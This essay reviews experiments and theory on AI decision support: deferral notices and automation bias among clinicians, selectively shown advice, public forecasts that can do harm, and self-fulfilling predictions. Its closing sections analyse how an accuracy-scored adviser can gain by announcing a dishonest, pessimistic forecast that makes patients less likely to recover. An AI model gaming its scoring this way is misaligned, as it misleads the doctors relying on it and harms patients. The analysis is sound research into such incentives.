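The rules for handing over a case assume that the person who receives it will decide as if the system did not exist. To test this, researchers ran an online experiment with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each clinician read nine short case histories from a set of 45, which the researchers wrote from the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three illnesses, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnosis.

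### Clinicians who see a notice instead of a prediction

The clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a program gave each of the three illnesses a score from 0 to 100. It made 135 predictions for the 45 patients, and the researchers picked out 28 that were only 10% accurate on average. They then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a notice, in place of those 28 scores, that the program was deferring to them. Both groups saw the remaining scores, which were 91% accurate on average. Before going on, the second group had to answer a question about what the notice meant. The correct answer was that the program might have predicted either that the patient had the illness or that they did not, and that the clinicians should make their own assessment.

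On the illnesses that the program mostly got wrong, the headline accuracy was 66% without AI (95% confidence interval 56% to 75%). It was 56% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions (46% to 66%) and 64% when they saw the notice instead (54% to 73%). The detailed results separate diagnosis from treatment and give somewhat lower figures:

| | Without AI | Saw the wrong predictions | Saw the notice |
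|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnosed an illness the patient did not have | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
| Missed an illness the patient had | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Gave a needless treatment | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
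| Missed a needed treatment | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

The drop in accuracy from the first column to the second is an example of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. The notice brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level in the first column and recovered a little under half of the loss in treatment accuracy.

The researchers also report that missed diagnoses rose from 39% with no AI to 46% with the notice, a relative increase of 18%. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a relative increase of 35%. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

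These misses matter more if a missed illness is worse than a needless treatment. Suppose clinicians make 100 treatment decisions and the patient needs treatment in half of them. If we assign a loss of 4 to each missed treatment and 1 to each needless one, the total loss is 82 without AI, about 110 with the wrong predictions and about 105 with the notice. The notice prevents about half the additional mistakes that the wrong predictions cause, but less than a fifth of the additional loss.

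One of the experiment's two important limits is that the researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to hide. A program in a hospital would not have those answers, so it would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. The researchers chose this design to separate how clinicians respond to a notice from how well a program picks the cases, but it means that their results are close to the best that hiding predictions could achieve.

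The other limit is that the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians may have been tired or hurried by the later cases and missed more treatments for that reason. The table gives this some support, since the group that saw wrong predictions missed needed treatments at nearly the same rate (41%) as the group that saw the notice (42%). The comparison between those two groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. It suggests that the notice prevented the needless treatments that wrong predictions caused, but not the missed ones. The headline figure of 35% makes it seem more certain than it is that the notice itself caused clinicians to miss treatments.

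The clinicians also knew that no patient depended on their answers. In a real ward they might check more carefully, or have less time to think about a blank space on the screen.

### Why a blank might look like good news

If the notice did cause misses, clinicians may have taken it as weak evidence against the hidden illness. That would explain why those who saw it diagnosed the illness less often, by 7 percentage points, whether or not the patient had it. They diagnosed it 54% of the time when it was present, compared with 61% without AI, and 21% of the time when it was absent, compared with 28%. The treatment decisions don't fit this explanation as well, since needless treatments stayed at about 40%.

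The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the program had found nothing, even though they had correctly answered a test question about what a deferral meant. Choosing the right definition from three options is easier than remembering it several cases later, with a patient's X-ray and blood tests on the same screen.

They also suggest *availability bias*, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind more easily. The program usually hid only some of its predictions for a patient. A clinician might see a high score for pneumonia, a low score for heart failure and a notice that the program has abstained on COPD. Pneumonia is then the obvious explanation, and the clinician may stop looking before considering COPD. A program that predicts only one thing could not have this effect.

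A third possibility is that the notice made clinicians hesitate. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the difficulty of the cases at 1.27 on average when they saw notices, compared with 1.17 without AI. If they had taken the notice as an all-clear, they should have found the cases easier. A clinician who finds a case difficult may leave an uncertain illness untreated because no treatment is the default.

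These explanations call for different remedies. If clinicians misread the notice, the program could use clearer wording, such as "COPD not assessed: not ruled out". If they understand it but hesitate, the hospital needs a fallback, such as a further test for each illness the program abstains on.

Experience with decision-support tools may also help. The notice raised missed treatments by only 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had already used such tools at work, compared with 13 points among the other 181. This is evidence against the idea that clinicians learn to ignore blanks by working with alarms that sound only when something is wrong, since those with the most practice should then have missed the most treatments. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the researchers did not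 design the study to compare such groups.

### A notice that improved people's judgement

An earlier experiment found that telling people the system had deferred to them made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The participants saw only difficult photographs, drawn from the 1% or so that the researchers' system would hand over to a person instead of sorting itself.

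Each participant judged 80 photographs, 20 under each of four conditions: the photograph alone, with a notice that the AI had deferred, with the AI's prediction, or with both. The AI had deferred on all 80, but participants were not told this.

| | No notice | Notice that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| Prediction | About 56.5% correct | About 59% correct |

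The figures in the bottom row follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. The notice raised accuracy by 3.5 points when there was no prediction (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues think participants inferred that the photograph was difficult and so concentrated harder. That is plausible, but they cannot check it because they did not record how long people spent on each photograph.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, because participants and the program tended to make the same mistakes. When the program was right about a photograph, most participants already agreed with it, and seeing its prediction without the notice raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, fewer participants agreed with it at first, so the prediction could mislead more of them, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points. Participants were also more likely to follow the program when they were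 unsure of their own answer.

These figures imply a rough rule for when to withhold the program's answer. If it is right with probability p, showing it changes accuracy by

5.1p − 8.7(1 − p)

percentage points, which is positive only when p is above 63%. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the program was right on half of them, and showing its answer therefore cost about 1.8 points. Among all the photographs that the system handed over in testing, it was right on 57.7%. If people responded in the same way to those, showing the answer would cost only about 0.7 points. A program doesn't have to be worse than the person for its answer to do harm, but the harm is small when it is right nearly 60% of the time.

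The notice also affects few decisions in this system. Of about 150,000 test photographs, the program handed over 1,297, so a gain of 3.5 points would correct about 45 of them. That may not matter much to a charity counting antelopes, but it would matter more in a clinic where a program hands over the cases in which a mistake is most dangerous.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result will hold for other tasks and users. They did give the same photographs to two people who worked with Serengeti images professionally, and the notice helped both, but two people are too few to show much.

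### Advice that appears only sometimes

When an adviser abstains on some cases, people may also respond differently to the advice they still receive. Noti and Chen (2022) studied this with 1,096 online workers in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Each worker read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each defendant, if released before trial, would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Workers gave their own estimate first, and in some cases they then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs.

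The researchers compared five groups of participants. The first never saw the algorithm's estimate, the second always saw it, and the third saw it for about a third of the defendants, chosen at random. The fourth saw it when a second program, trained on 6,250 earlier predictions, rated the algorithm as likely to be more accurate than the participant's first estimate. The fifth saw it exactly when it was more accurate, which was possible only because the researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do.

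Scores in the table are 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. *Advice influence* is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the algorithm's, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it.

| When participants saw the advice | Score | Advice influence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the learned program chose | 0.781 | 0.81 |
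| Whenever it was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

People gave the advice more than twice as much weight when they saw it only some of the time, even when it was shown at random. In the random group, participants who saw less advice also followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect*, and suggest that people stop paying attention to advice they always see.

The difference between the groups is large, but the reason for it is uncertain. If each case in the random group had an independent one-in-three chance of advice, most participants would have seen advice for between 27% and 40% of defendants. We can infer little from a trend within that range about what happens at 100%. Participants may also have moved towards the advice because they took its appearance as a sign that their first estimate was wrong. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

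Advice can have more influence without improving decisions. The group shown advice at random gave it much more weight than the group that always saw it, but scored lower. The learned program did better because it showed the advice at useful times, giving or withholding it correctly in 74% of cases, compared with 58% for the random arrangement.

The learned program also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as a prediction that the defendant will break the terms, participants with the learned program wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept them, compared with 38% for participants who always saw the advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42%. About 326 of every 1,000 defendants in this experiment broke the terms, so the learned program led to roughly 102 fewer false alarms and 31 more misses per 1,000 defendants.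 It is therefore better only if a miss is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At the 4-to-1 ratio from the clinic example, always showing the advice would have been slightly better.

Always seeing advice also changed the estimates that people made before they saw it. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Participants without advice gave a zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. With the learned program, participants still gave a zero in 11.0% of cases. Withholding advice in some cases may therefore help people keep a skill that the advisory system lacks.

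This experiment doesn't show how missing advice affects a decision that someone has yet to make. When no advice appeared, the participant's first estimate became final, so the missing advice could not influence it. The clinicians, by contrast, saw the notice before they decided.

### Fact-checkers who see the probability

Some economists argue that an adviser should withhold some information to keep people working. A fact-checker who sees that the AI is 95% sure may stop checking the sources, but would keep checking if given a vaguer answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) cites theoretical work by Athey and colleagues (2020) and an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in support of this idea, then tests it in an online experiment.

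Participants classified statements as true or false and earned money for accuracy. The AI, GPT-4o, supplied a calibrated probability, x, that each statement was true. The method centers on V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. If the AI alone picks the more likely answer, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

The following invented figures show how to use V:

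| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 95% | 88% | AI |
| 20% or 80% | 80% | 78% | AI |
| 40% or 60% | 60% | 71% | Person |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Person |

Comparing people's accuracy with and without a detail shows whether the adviser should hide it. In one hypothetical case, statements with probabilities of 20% and 80% are equally common, and people have to make every decision. If the adviser shows each statement's probability, people are right 78% of the time. If it hides the probabilities, people know only that the average is 50%, and are right 70% of the time. For statements at 40% and 60%, the figures are 71% and 70%. Hiding the probabilities therefore lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points in the first case and 1 point in the second.

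Withholding would help if, for example, people checked so carelessly after seeing 40% or 60% that they were right only 68% of the time, compared with 70% when left at 50%. But merging cases with different probabilities can never raise accuracy if V is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The researchers can then rule out every scheme for hiding or blurring the AI's probability without testing each one.

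V was convex in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgement only slightly less precise, and the benefit of the additional information outweighed that loss. This is strong evidence against strategically withholding predictions in this setting.

People also gave the AI too little weight. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that errors in how people revised their beliefs caused at least 7.7% of wrong classifications. They attribute the problem almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge, rather than to distrust of the AI. For example, suppose the AI gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, or odds of 3:7, and a person's own knowledge should double those odds. The correct result is 6:7, or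 46%, so the person should answer "false". If they overrate their knowledge and quadruple the odds instead, they get 12:7, or 63%, and answer "true". Showing this person how often they are wrong might correct the mistake, but telling them how accurate the AI is would not.

The method depends on an important assumption, that people respond to a given probability in the same way whatever rule the adviser follows for showing it. Agarwal and colleagues checked this in a second experiment. They used V to predict how accurate people would be under five policies, and then tried all five:

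| Policy | Confident cases | Uncertain cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate and show | AI decides | Person sees the probability | Most accurate |
| Automate and withhold | AI decides | Person decides without AI | No detectable difference from the most accurate |
| Always show | Person sees the probability | Person sees the probability | Most accurate when people make every decision |
| Traffic light | Person sees one of three levels | Person sees one of three levels | No detectable difference from always showing |
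| Never show | Person decides without AI | Person decides without AI | Significantly worse than always showing |

The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five policies. This supports the assumption well, but the test was incomplete, because under each policy a person had help with either all the statements they judged or none of them. If advice has more influence when people get it only some of the time, as Noti and Chen found, V would change with the policy. An adviser that shows its prediction for some of a person's cases and abstains on others would need a separate test.

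The second row also shows that once the AI handles the confident cases by itself, showing people its probability for the rest makes almost no difference, which limits the case against withholding it. A probability near 50% tells them little that would change their answer. The theory of recommendation dependence predicts a gain from withholding probabilities in this range, but the gain can be too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

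People add less accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues used V to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this from the earlier participants' responses and did not run a new experiment with people.

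### Differences that could explain the results

The clinicians seem to have relied too much on the AI and the fact-checkers too little, but both groups may have behaved in the same way. Someone who always moves halfway towards the advice will seem to rely on it too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. The clinicians' accuracy dropped on predictions that the researchers chose because they were mostly wrong, and giving any weight to such predictions does harm. On the 107 predictions that were mostly right, the clinicians who saw them made the correct diagnosis 86% of the time, compared with 80% without AI and 91% for the program, so they gave the program too little weight on those cases.

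The form of the prediction may explain why showing uncertain advice hurt the people sorting photographs but not the fact-checkers. The photograph program reported only whether there was an animal, even when it was close to guessing. The fact-checkers saw a probability, so they could tell when a prediction was uncertain.

The notice of deferral helped people judge photographs but may have harmed patients, and the two tasks differed in several ways. Half of the photographs contained an animal, and participants had to choose an answer on the same scale either way, so they had no obvious default. Clinicians, however, could leave an illness untreated by doing nothing. Each photograph also had only one prediction to hide, whereas clinicians saw the notice alongside scores for the patient's other possible illnesses. If those scores distracted clinicians from the illness whose score was hidden, a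 program that abstains on a whole patient might do less harm than one that abstains on a single illness.

The wording of the notice also varied. "AI model deferred" suggests that the photograph was hard, while the "not required" message in the user studies by Giacchetta and colleagues suggests that the case was easy.

What users know also matters. The fact-checkers had knowledge of their own, and combining their judgement with the AI's was more accurate than using the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), where people had only part of the AI's information and did better with a simple recommendation than with its full assessment. In that setting the AI would have done better alone. Clinicians are closer to the fact-checkers, since they can examine a patient and notice things that are not in the record. However, the clinicians in the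 online experiment had only a written case, an X-ray and test results.

A hospital could test several of these explanations in one trial by randomizing the wording of the notice, whether the program hides one prediction or all of them, and whether doctors record a provisional diagnosis before they see the notice. The trial would also need a comparison group of doctors who work without AI throughout, rather than a comparison with every doctor's first few cases.

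## Can a public forecast leave everyone worse off than silence?

An accurate public forecast can leave everyone worse off than if nobody had heard it, even when they all interpret it perfectly and it doesn't change the event it predicts. Blackwell's theorem, that information cannot hurt someone who reads it correctly, covers only a person deciding alone. A doctor using a risk score to decide about one patient is close to this case, because other doctors' decisions hardly matter. But a weather service or a central bank speaks to thousands of people at once, and what each of them does with the forecast affects the others.

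### Insurance that comes too late

Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of corn and the other will harvest nothing, and each is equally likely to get the corn. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he has, so an extra sack matters less to someone who already has many. If they agree in advance to split the harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

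If a perfect forecast names the lucky farmer before the two farmers agree to share, that farmer no longer has any reason to share. One ends up with a utility of 10 and the other with 0, so before the forecast each expects a utility of 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks would give the same utility, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet.

This is a small version of an argument in Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). He concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they trade.

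Each farmer would still like to see the forecast alone. A farmer who saw it secretly would refuse to share when she would have 100 sacks and agree when she would have none. Her expected utility would be 8.54, and the other farmer's would be 3.54. If he found out she had seen the forecast, he would realize she agrees to share only when she will have nothing. He would refuse, and each farmer's expected utility would return to 5.

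People may therefore spend a lot on forecasts that are worth little to the group. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse would not pay the full $100 himself, but several equally confident owners would share the cost. Strong demand for a forecast is poor evidence that publishing it does any good.

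The harm depends on when the forecast is released. Hirshleifer finds that once people have traded to the positions they want, they have no reason to oppose releasing the information. If the farmers sign their agreement before the forecast is released, the forecast cannot undo it.

A forecast can also help people produce more, for example by letting the lucky farmer prepare for a larger harvest. If the forecast comes before the agreement, the harvest would have to double to 200 sacks to make up for the lost insurance. If it comes afterwards, any increase benefits both farmers, and a harvest of 120 sacks would give each a utility of 7.75. The forecaster should therefore delay the forecast until people have insured themselves, rather than withhold it permanently.

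### Why people follow a public forecast too closely

A public forecast can also do harm when nobody needs insurance. Traders want to know what an asset is worth, but they also profit from guessing what other traders will think it is worth. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large population of such people. Each person chooses a number c and has a loss of

(1 − r)(c − θ)² + r(D − D̄).

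Here θ is the true value, D is the average squared distance between this person's number and everyone else's, and D̄ is the average of D across the population. The *coordination weight* r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other relative to matching θ. The second term averages to zero across the population, because one person can match the others better than average only if someone else matches them worse than average, so welfare depends only on how close people's numbers are to θ.

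Each person has a private signal of θ with precision b, and the errors in these signals are independent. Everyone also hears the same public forecast, which has precision a. A person's best choice is (1 − r) times their estimate of θ plus r times their estimate of the average choice.

The forecast is a better guide to other people's choices than to the facts, because they have heard it too. Suppose the forecast is 0, a trader's private signal is 8, and the two are equally precise. Her estimate of θ is 4. But she expects the other traders' estimates to average 2, and expects them to think that everyone else's average 1. The more she cares about what others will do, the closer her choice should be to the forecast.

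To find out how far people move, suppose that everyone gives a weight of k to their private signal and 1 − k to the forecast. A person who expects this will do best by giving their own signal a weight of (1 − r + rk) × b/(a + b). In equilibrium, this weight must also equal k, which gives

k = b(1 − r)/(a + b(1 − r)).

A person who cared only about the facts would use b/(a + b), which is larger whenever r is above zero. The expected squared error of people's choices is (1 − k)²/a + k²/b, or

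[a + b(1 − r)²]/[a + b(1 − r)]².

Without a forecast, everyone uses their private signal and the expected loss is 1/b. Silence is better when the loss with the forecast is higher than this, that is, when

ab + b²(1 − r)² > a² + 2ab(1 − r) + b²(1 − r)².

The terms in b² cancel. Dividing the rest by a leaves

a < b(2r − 1).

The table uses r = 0.75 and b = 10:

| Precision of the forecast | Weight people give it | Weight its precision justifies | Expected loss | Expected loss with the justified weight |
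|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | – | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 29% | 9% | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 20% | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.068 | 0.050 |

A forecast with a precision of 1 would reduce the loss slightly if people gave it the weight its precision justifies. Because they give it three times that weight, it raises the loss by a third compared with silence. Everyone is in the same position before the signals arrive, so everyone expects to be worse off with the forecast. It needs a precision of 5 to do as well as silence.

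These people interpret the forecast correctly, and none of them could do better by changing only their own choice, so they are not making the mistakes that made information harmful to a single decision maker. The condition for silence cannot hold when r is 0.5 or less, and a public forecast is always better than none for people who have no private information.

The result depends on assuming that coordination is worthless to society. In other economic models, people benefit as a group from acting alike, and more precise public information then raises welfare. Morris and Shin also show that people who want to avoid doing what others do give too much weight to their private signals rather than to public information.

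### How imprecise are public forecasts?

Morris and Shin give examples of official statistics that may have been too noisy. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile. In Britain, some people blamed flawed earnings data for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. The worry is therefore practical, but neither example shows that silence would have been better.

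Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the model supports publishing. Making an existing forecast more precise does harm only if a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. Harm therefore requires the variance of the forecast's error to be more than eight times that of one person's private signal. In the example with r = 0.75 and b = 10, the loss is greatest when the forecast's precision is 1.25, and any improvement beyond that reduces the loss.

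Compared with complete silence, a forecast breaks even at a precision of b(2r − 1), which is always below b, so a forecast as precise as one person's private signal is always better than none. Svensson considers that level of precision a conservative standard for central banks, which spend far more on studying the economy than any private trader does. He cites Romer and Romer (2000), who found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He also points out that complete silence is impossible in practice, because some public information always exists.

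In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions but add that the break-even precision can still be high when r is close to 1. For example, it is 9 when r = 0.95 and b = 10. They also question the assumption that the forecaster's errors are unrelated to everyone else's, since a central bank may share the market's mistaken conventional wisdom.

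In their example, r is 0.5 and the bank has two sources of information, one of which shares an error with people's private signals. The bank can publish its best estimate from both sources or use only the independent one. If the sources are equally precise, the best estimate is twice as precise as the independent source. But the expected loss is higher when the bank publishes the best estimate (0.389) than when it uses only the independent source (0.347), because the best estimate partly repeats an error that people already have.

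This is a good argument for independent forecasts but not for silence, which has a loss of 0.5 in the same example. Svensson also disputes the numbers, and thinks it more reasonable to assume that the shared error is half as large in the bank's source. Under that assumption, publishing the best estimate gives a loss of 0.2, and the independent forecast no longer has an advantage.

The case for silence may be stronger when the forecaster can act on its information directly. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, add a central bank that also intervenes in the economy, and report that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case against disclosure. For a forecaster that can only publish, though, Svensson's reply implies that silence is better only when the forecast is less precise than what a typical listener already knows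 and people care more about matching each other than about matching the facts.

### Telling fewer people, or telling them less clearly

A forecaster can also give its forecast to only some people. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, show that it should always make the forecast as precise as it can, but sometimes limit who receives it. Recipients improve their estimates, and they have less reason to overreact when they know that many others haven't heard the forecast. The best share of people to tell, which Cornand and Heinemann derive in the 2006 version of the paper, is

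(a + b)/(3rb),

or everyone if this is more than 1. With r = 0.75, b = 10 and a = 1, the share is 49%.

The next table applies the model to this case. The last two columns give each person's total loss, including the part that depends on matching others.

| Who hears the forecast | Average squared error | Complete loss of those who hear it | Complete loss of those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.100 | – | 0.025 |
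| 49% of people | 0.097 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Everyone | 0.133 | 0.033 | – |

Partial release has the lowest average error, but it improves on silence by only 3%, and the people left out are worse off than under either of the other policies. They know at least as much about θ as they would under silence, but they lose to the recipients, who can better guess what others will do. Everyone gains in expectation if the forecaster picks recipients at random, but if it always tells the same insiders, the policy mainly transfers money to them.

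When a forecast is precise enough to be worth publishing, limiting who sees it helps even less. With a precision of 10, the best policy is to tell 89% of people, which lowers the average error only from 0.068 to 0.067.

Cornand and Heinemann suggest that a central bank could limit its audience by briefing a few journalists, giving speeches without publishing them, or placing information deep in its website. The problem is that the forecast could leak. Recipients may prefer to keep it secret to preserve their advantage, but market prices can reveal what informed traders know. Cornand and Heinemann argue that leaked information is less harmful than an official announcement, because people who hear it cannot be sure that everyone else has.

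The alternative to limiting the audience is to tell everyone, but ambiguously. If people interpret a vague statement in different ways, they no longer all share the same error, and the statement becomes a weaker guide to what others will do. In *Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures*, Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014) show that in theory ambiguity can reduce overreaction as much as telling fewer people. In their laboratory experiment, both methods reduced overreaction, though by less than the theory predicts. In the 2012 preprint, they prefer ambiguity because limiting the audience is unfair and increasingly difficult.

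People may also overreact less than the model assumes. Cornand and Heinemann cite an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker (2003) in which participants mostly responded sensibly to information but hardly considered how others would reason about each other. In the example with a precision of 1, suppose each person allows for the others having heard the forecast but assumes that they simply estimate θ. People then give the forecast a weight of 15%, and the loss is 0.095, so publishing is better than silence. If they reason one step further, the weight is 20% and the loss is 0.103. The forecast therefore does harm only if people think several steps ahead, which is a reason to doubt that silence would often help real listeners.

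### One forecast for very many people

Morris and Shin also consider a central bank that cares about the average choice, such as total investment, instead of each person's error. With many people, the errors in their private signals tend to cancel out, but the error in the public forecast does not, because it shifts everyone's choice in the same direction.

In the example with a precision of 1, people give the forecast a weight of 29%. If the forecast is too high by 1, the average choice is too high by about 0.29, whether a thousand people heard it or a million. Without the forecast, the average choice of a million people would be almost exactly right. Judged by the average choice, silence is better than any imperfect forecast, however little people care about matching each other. But Morris and Shin call the example simplistic, because people's private information usually comes from overlapping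 sources. The errors in that information then don't fully cancel, and a forecast from an independent source could improve even the average choice.

The point about shared error applies to any adviser that gives the same forecast to a whole population. Overreaction also requires that people want to match each other and know that the others have heard the same forecast. Doctors treating separate patients have little reason to do so, so their r is close to zero. In Morris and Shin's model, a public forecast would leave them better off on average than silence.

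An influential adviser may also learn less from the people it advises. Morris and Shin note that people who give their own information little weight have less reason to gather it. Morris, Shin and Tong add that a central bank watches markets to decide what to do next, so the more it shapes traders' beliefs, the more prices reflect its own opinion. The bank could then mistake prices that match its forecast for independent evidence that the forecast was right.

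## Should a system decline to predict when the prediction changes the outcome?

Many forecasts change the event they predict, unlike those in Morris and Shin's model, which change what people do but not the value being forecast. A *performative prediction* changes the probability of what it predicts. If it is correct once people have heard it and acted on it, it is also a *self-fulfilling prediction*.

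Suppose a program forecasts intensive-care patients' chances of recovery. When the forecast is below 30%, doctors withdraw treatment and 10% of the patients recover. Otherwise, they continue treatment and 50% recover. For the same patients, a forecast of either 10% or 50% would therefore look perfectly calibrated in the hospital's records, but 40 more patients in every 100 would recover after a forecast of 50%.

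### How accuracy scoring picks the worse outcome

A correct forecast of probability q still has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q), because even a forecaster who knows q cannot know the result. The expected loss is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. An adviser scored on accuracy therefore does better by announcing 10%, which leaves patients untreated, because outcomes are easier to predict without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model can harm patients while looking accurate, and in this case the scoring also gives the adviser an incentive to cause the harm.

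Suppose the adviser can now abstain for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.15, it still predicts 10%, because the expected penalty for that forecast is only 0.09. If the penalty is 0.05, it abstains and the doctors continue treatment. But it also abstains on every other question where q(1 − q) is above 0.05, or where the probability is between about 5% and 95%, even though most of those forecasts may influence nobody. No other fixed penalty solves the problem, because any penalty low enough to prevent the 10% forecast also makes the adviser abstain on every probability between 10% and 90%. Abstention then depends on how uncertain an event is, even though the harm comes from what the doctors do with the forecast.

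Abstaining helps these patients only because their doctors continue treatment by default. In a hospital that stops treatment after a few days unless a forecast supports continuing, abstaining would lead to the same 10% recovery rate as the pessimistic forecast.

### What proper scoring rules can and cannot do

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert who knows how each possible report would change the outcome and chooses the report with the best expected score. A report is honest, or self-fulfilling, if it matches what the expert believes will happen once the report is out. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report gets the best expected score when reports don't influence the outcome. The paper proves that when they do, for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one honest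 report in which the expert expects to score better with a different one. If the outcome responds smoothly to the report, in a way drawn at random from a broad class, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero.

To see why, suppose the doctors don't use a cut-off but adjust the intensity of care to the forecast, so that the chance of recovery is 15% plus a quarter of the forecast. Only "20%" comes true, since 15% + 5% = 20%. If the forecast is p and the resulting chance of recovery is q, the expected Brier loss is

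(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term penalizes inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the expert can reduce it by pushing recovery closer to zero. Announcing "20%" has an expected loss of 0.160. The loss is lowest, at 0.149, when the expert announces "5%", knowing that about 16% of patients will then recover. This forecast understates the chance of recovery by 11 percentage points and makes recovery less likely.

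Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on this error. For a yes-or-no outcome under the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, the limit is 1/4 × 45 = 11.25 points, which equals the expert's error.

With two possible outcomes, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the hospital likes, but its penalties must grow exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when the influence is 1/4, such a rule must penalize a small error near 90% almost 500 million times as heavily as the same error near 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule this precise must penalize the same error far more heavily at some forecasts than at others, which makes it impractical to use for paying people and probably for training computer programs.

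Even that rule would favor one self-fulfilling forecast over another, but the hospital can choose which one. It could, for example, keep the Brier score and add a bonus of 1 for every patient who recovers. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule is still proper. In the original example, "50%" now earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, while "10%" earns 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, so the adviser prefers the better outcome. But when care varies gradually with the forecast, the same bonus makes the forecast too high instead of too low. The adviser announces "30%" when 22.5% will recover.

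With three or more outcomes, such as recovery, survival with severe disability and death, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. In 948 simulated situations with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best report under the Brier score and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The influence in these simulations was randomly generated, so they don't show how large the errors would be in a hospital.

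Training a program differently can remove the incentive. In *repeated risk minimization*, each new version of the program is trained on the outcomes that followed the previous version's forecasts, as if those outcomes were fixed. If the original hospital's first version predicts 40%, treatment continues, half of the patients recover, and every later version predicts 50%. If the first version predicts 20%, every later version predicts 10%. The later forecasts are accurate, and the program has no incentive to favor either one, but this does not help patients whose hospital started with a pessimistic version.

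### When no announced forecast can be right

*Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients when a program predicts a risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. No prediction for these patients can be accurate, because 20% of them die if the program announces a figure above 70%, and 90% die if it announces 70% or less.

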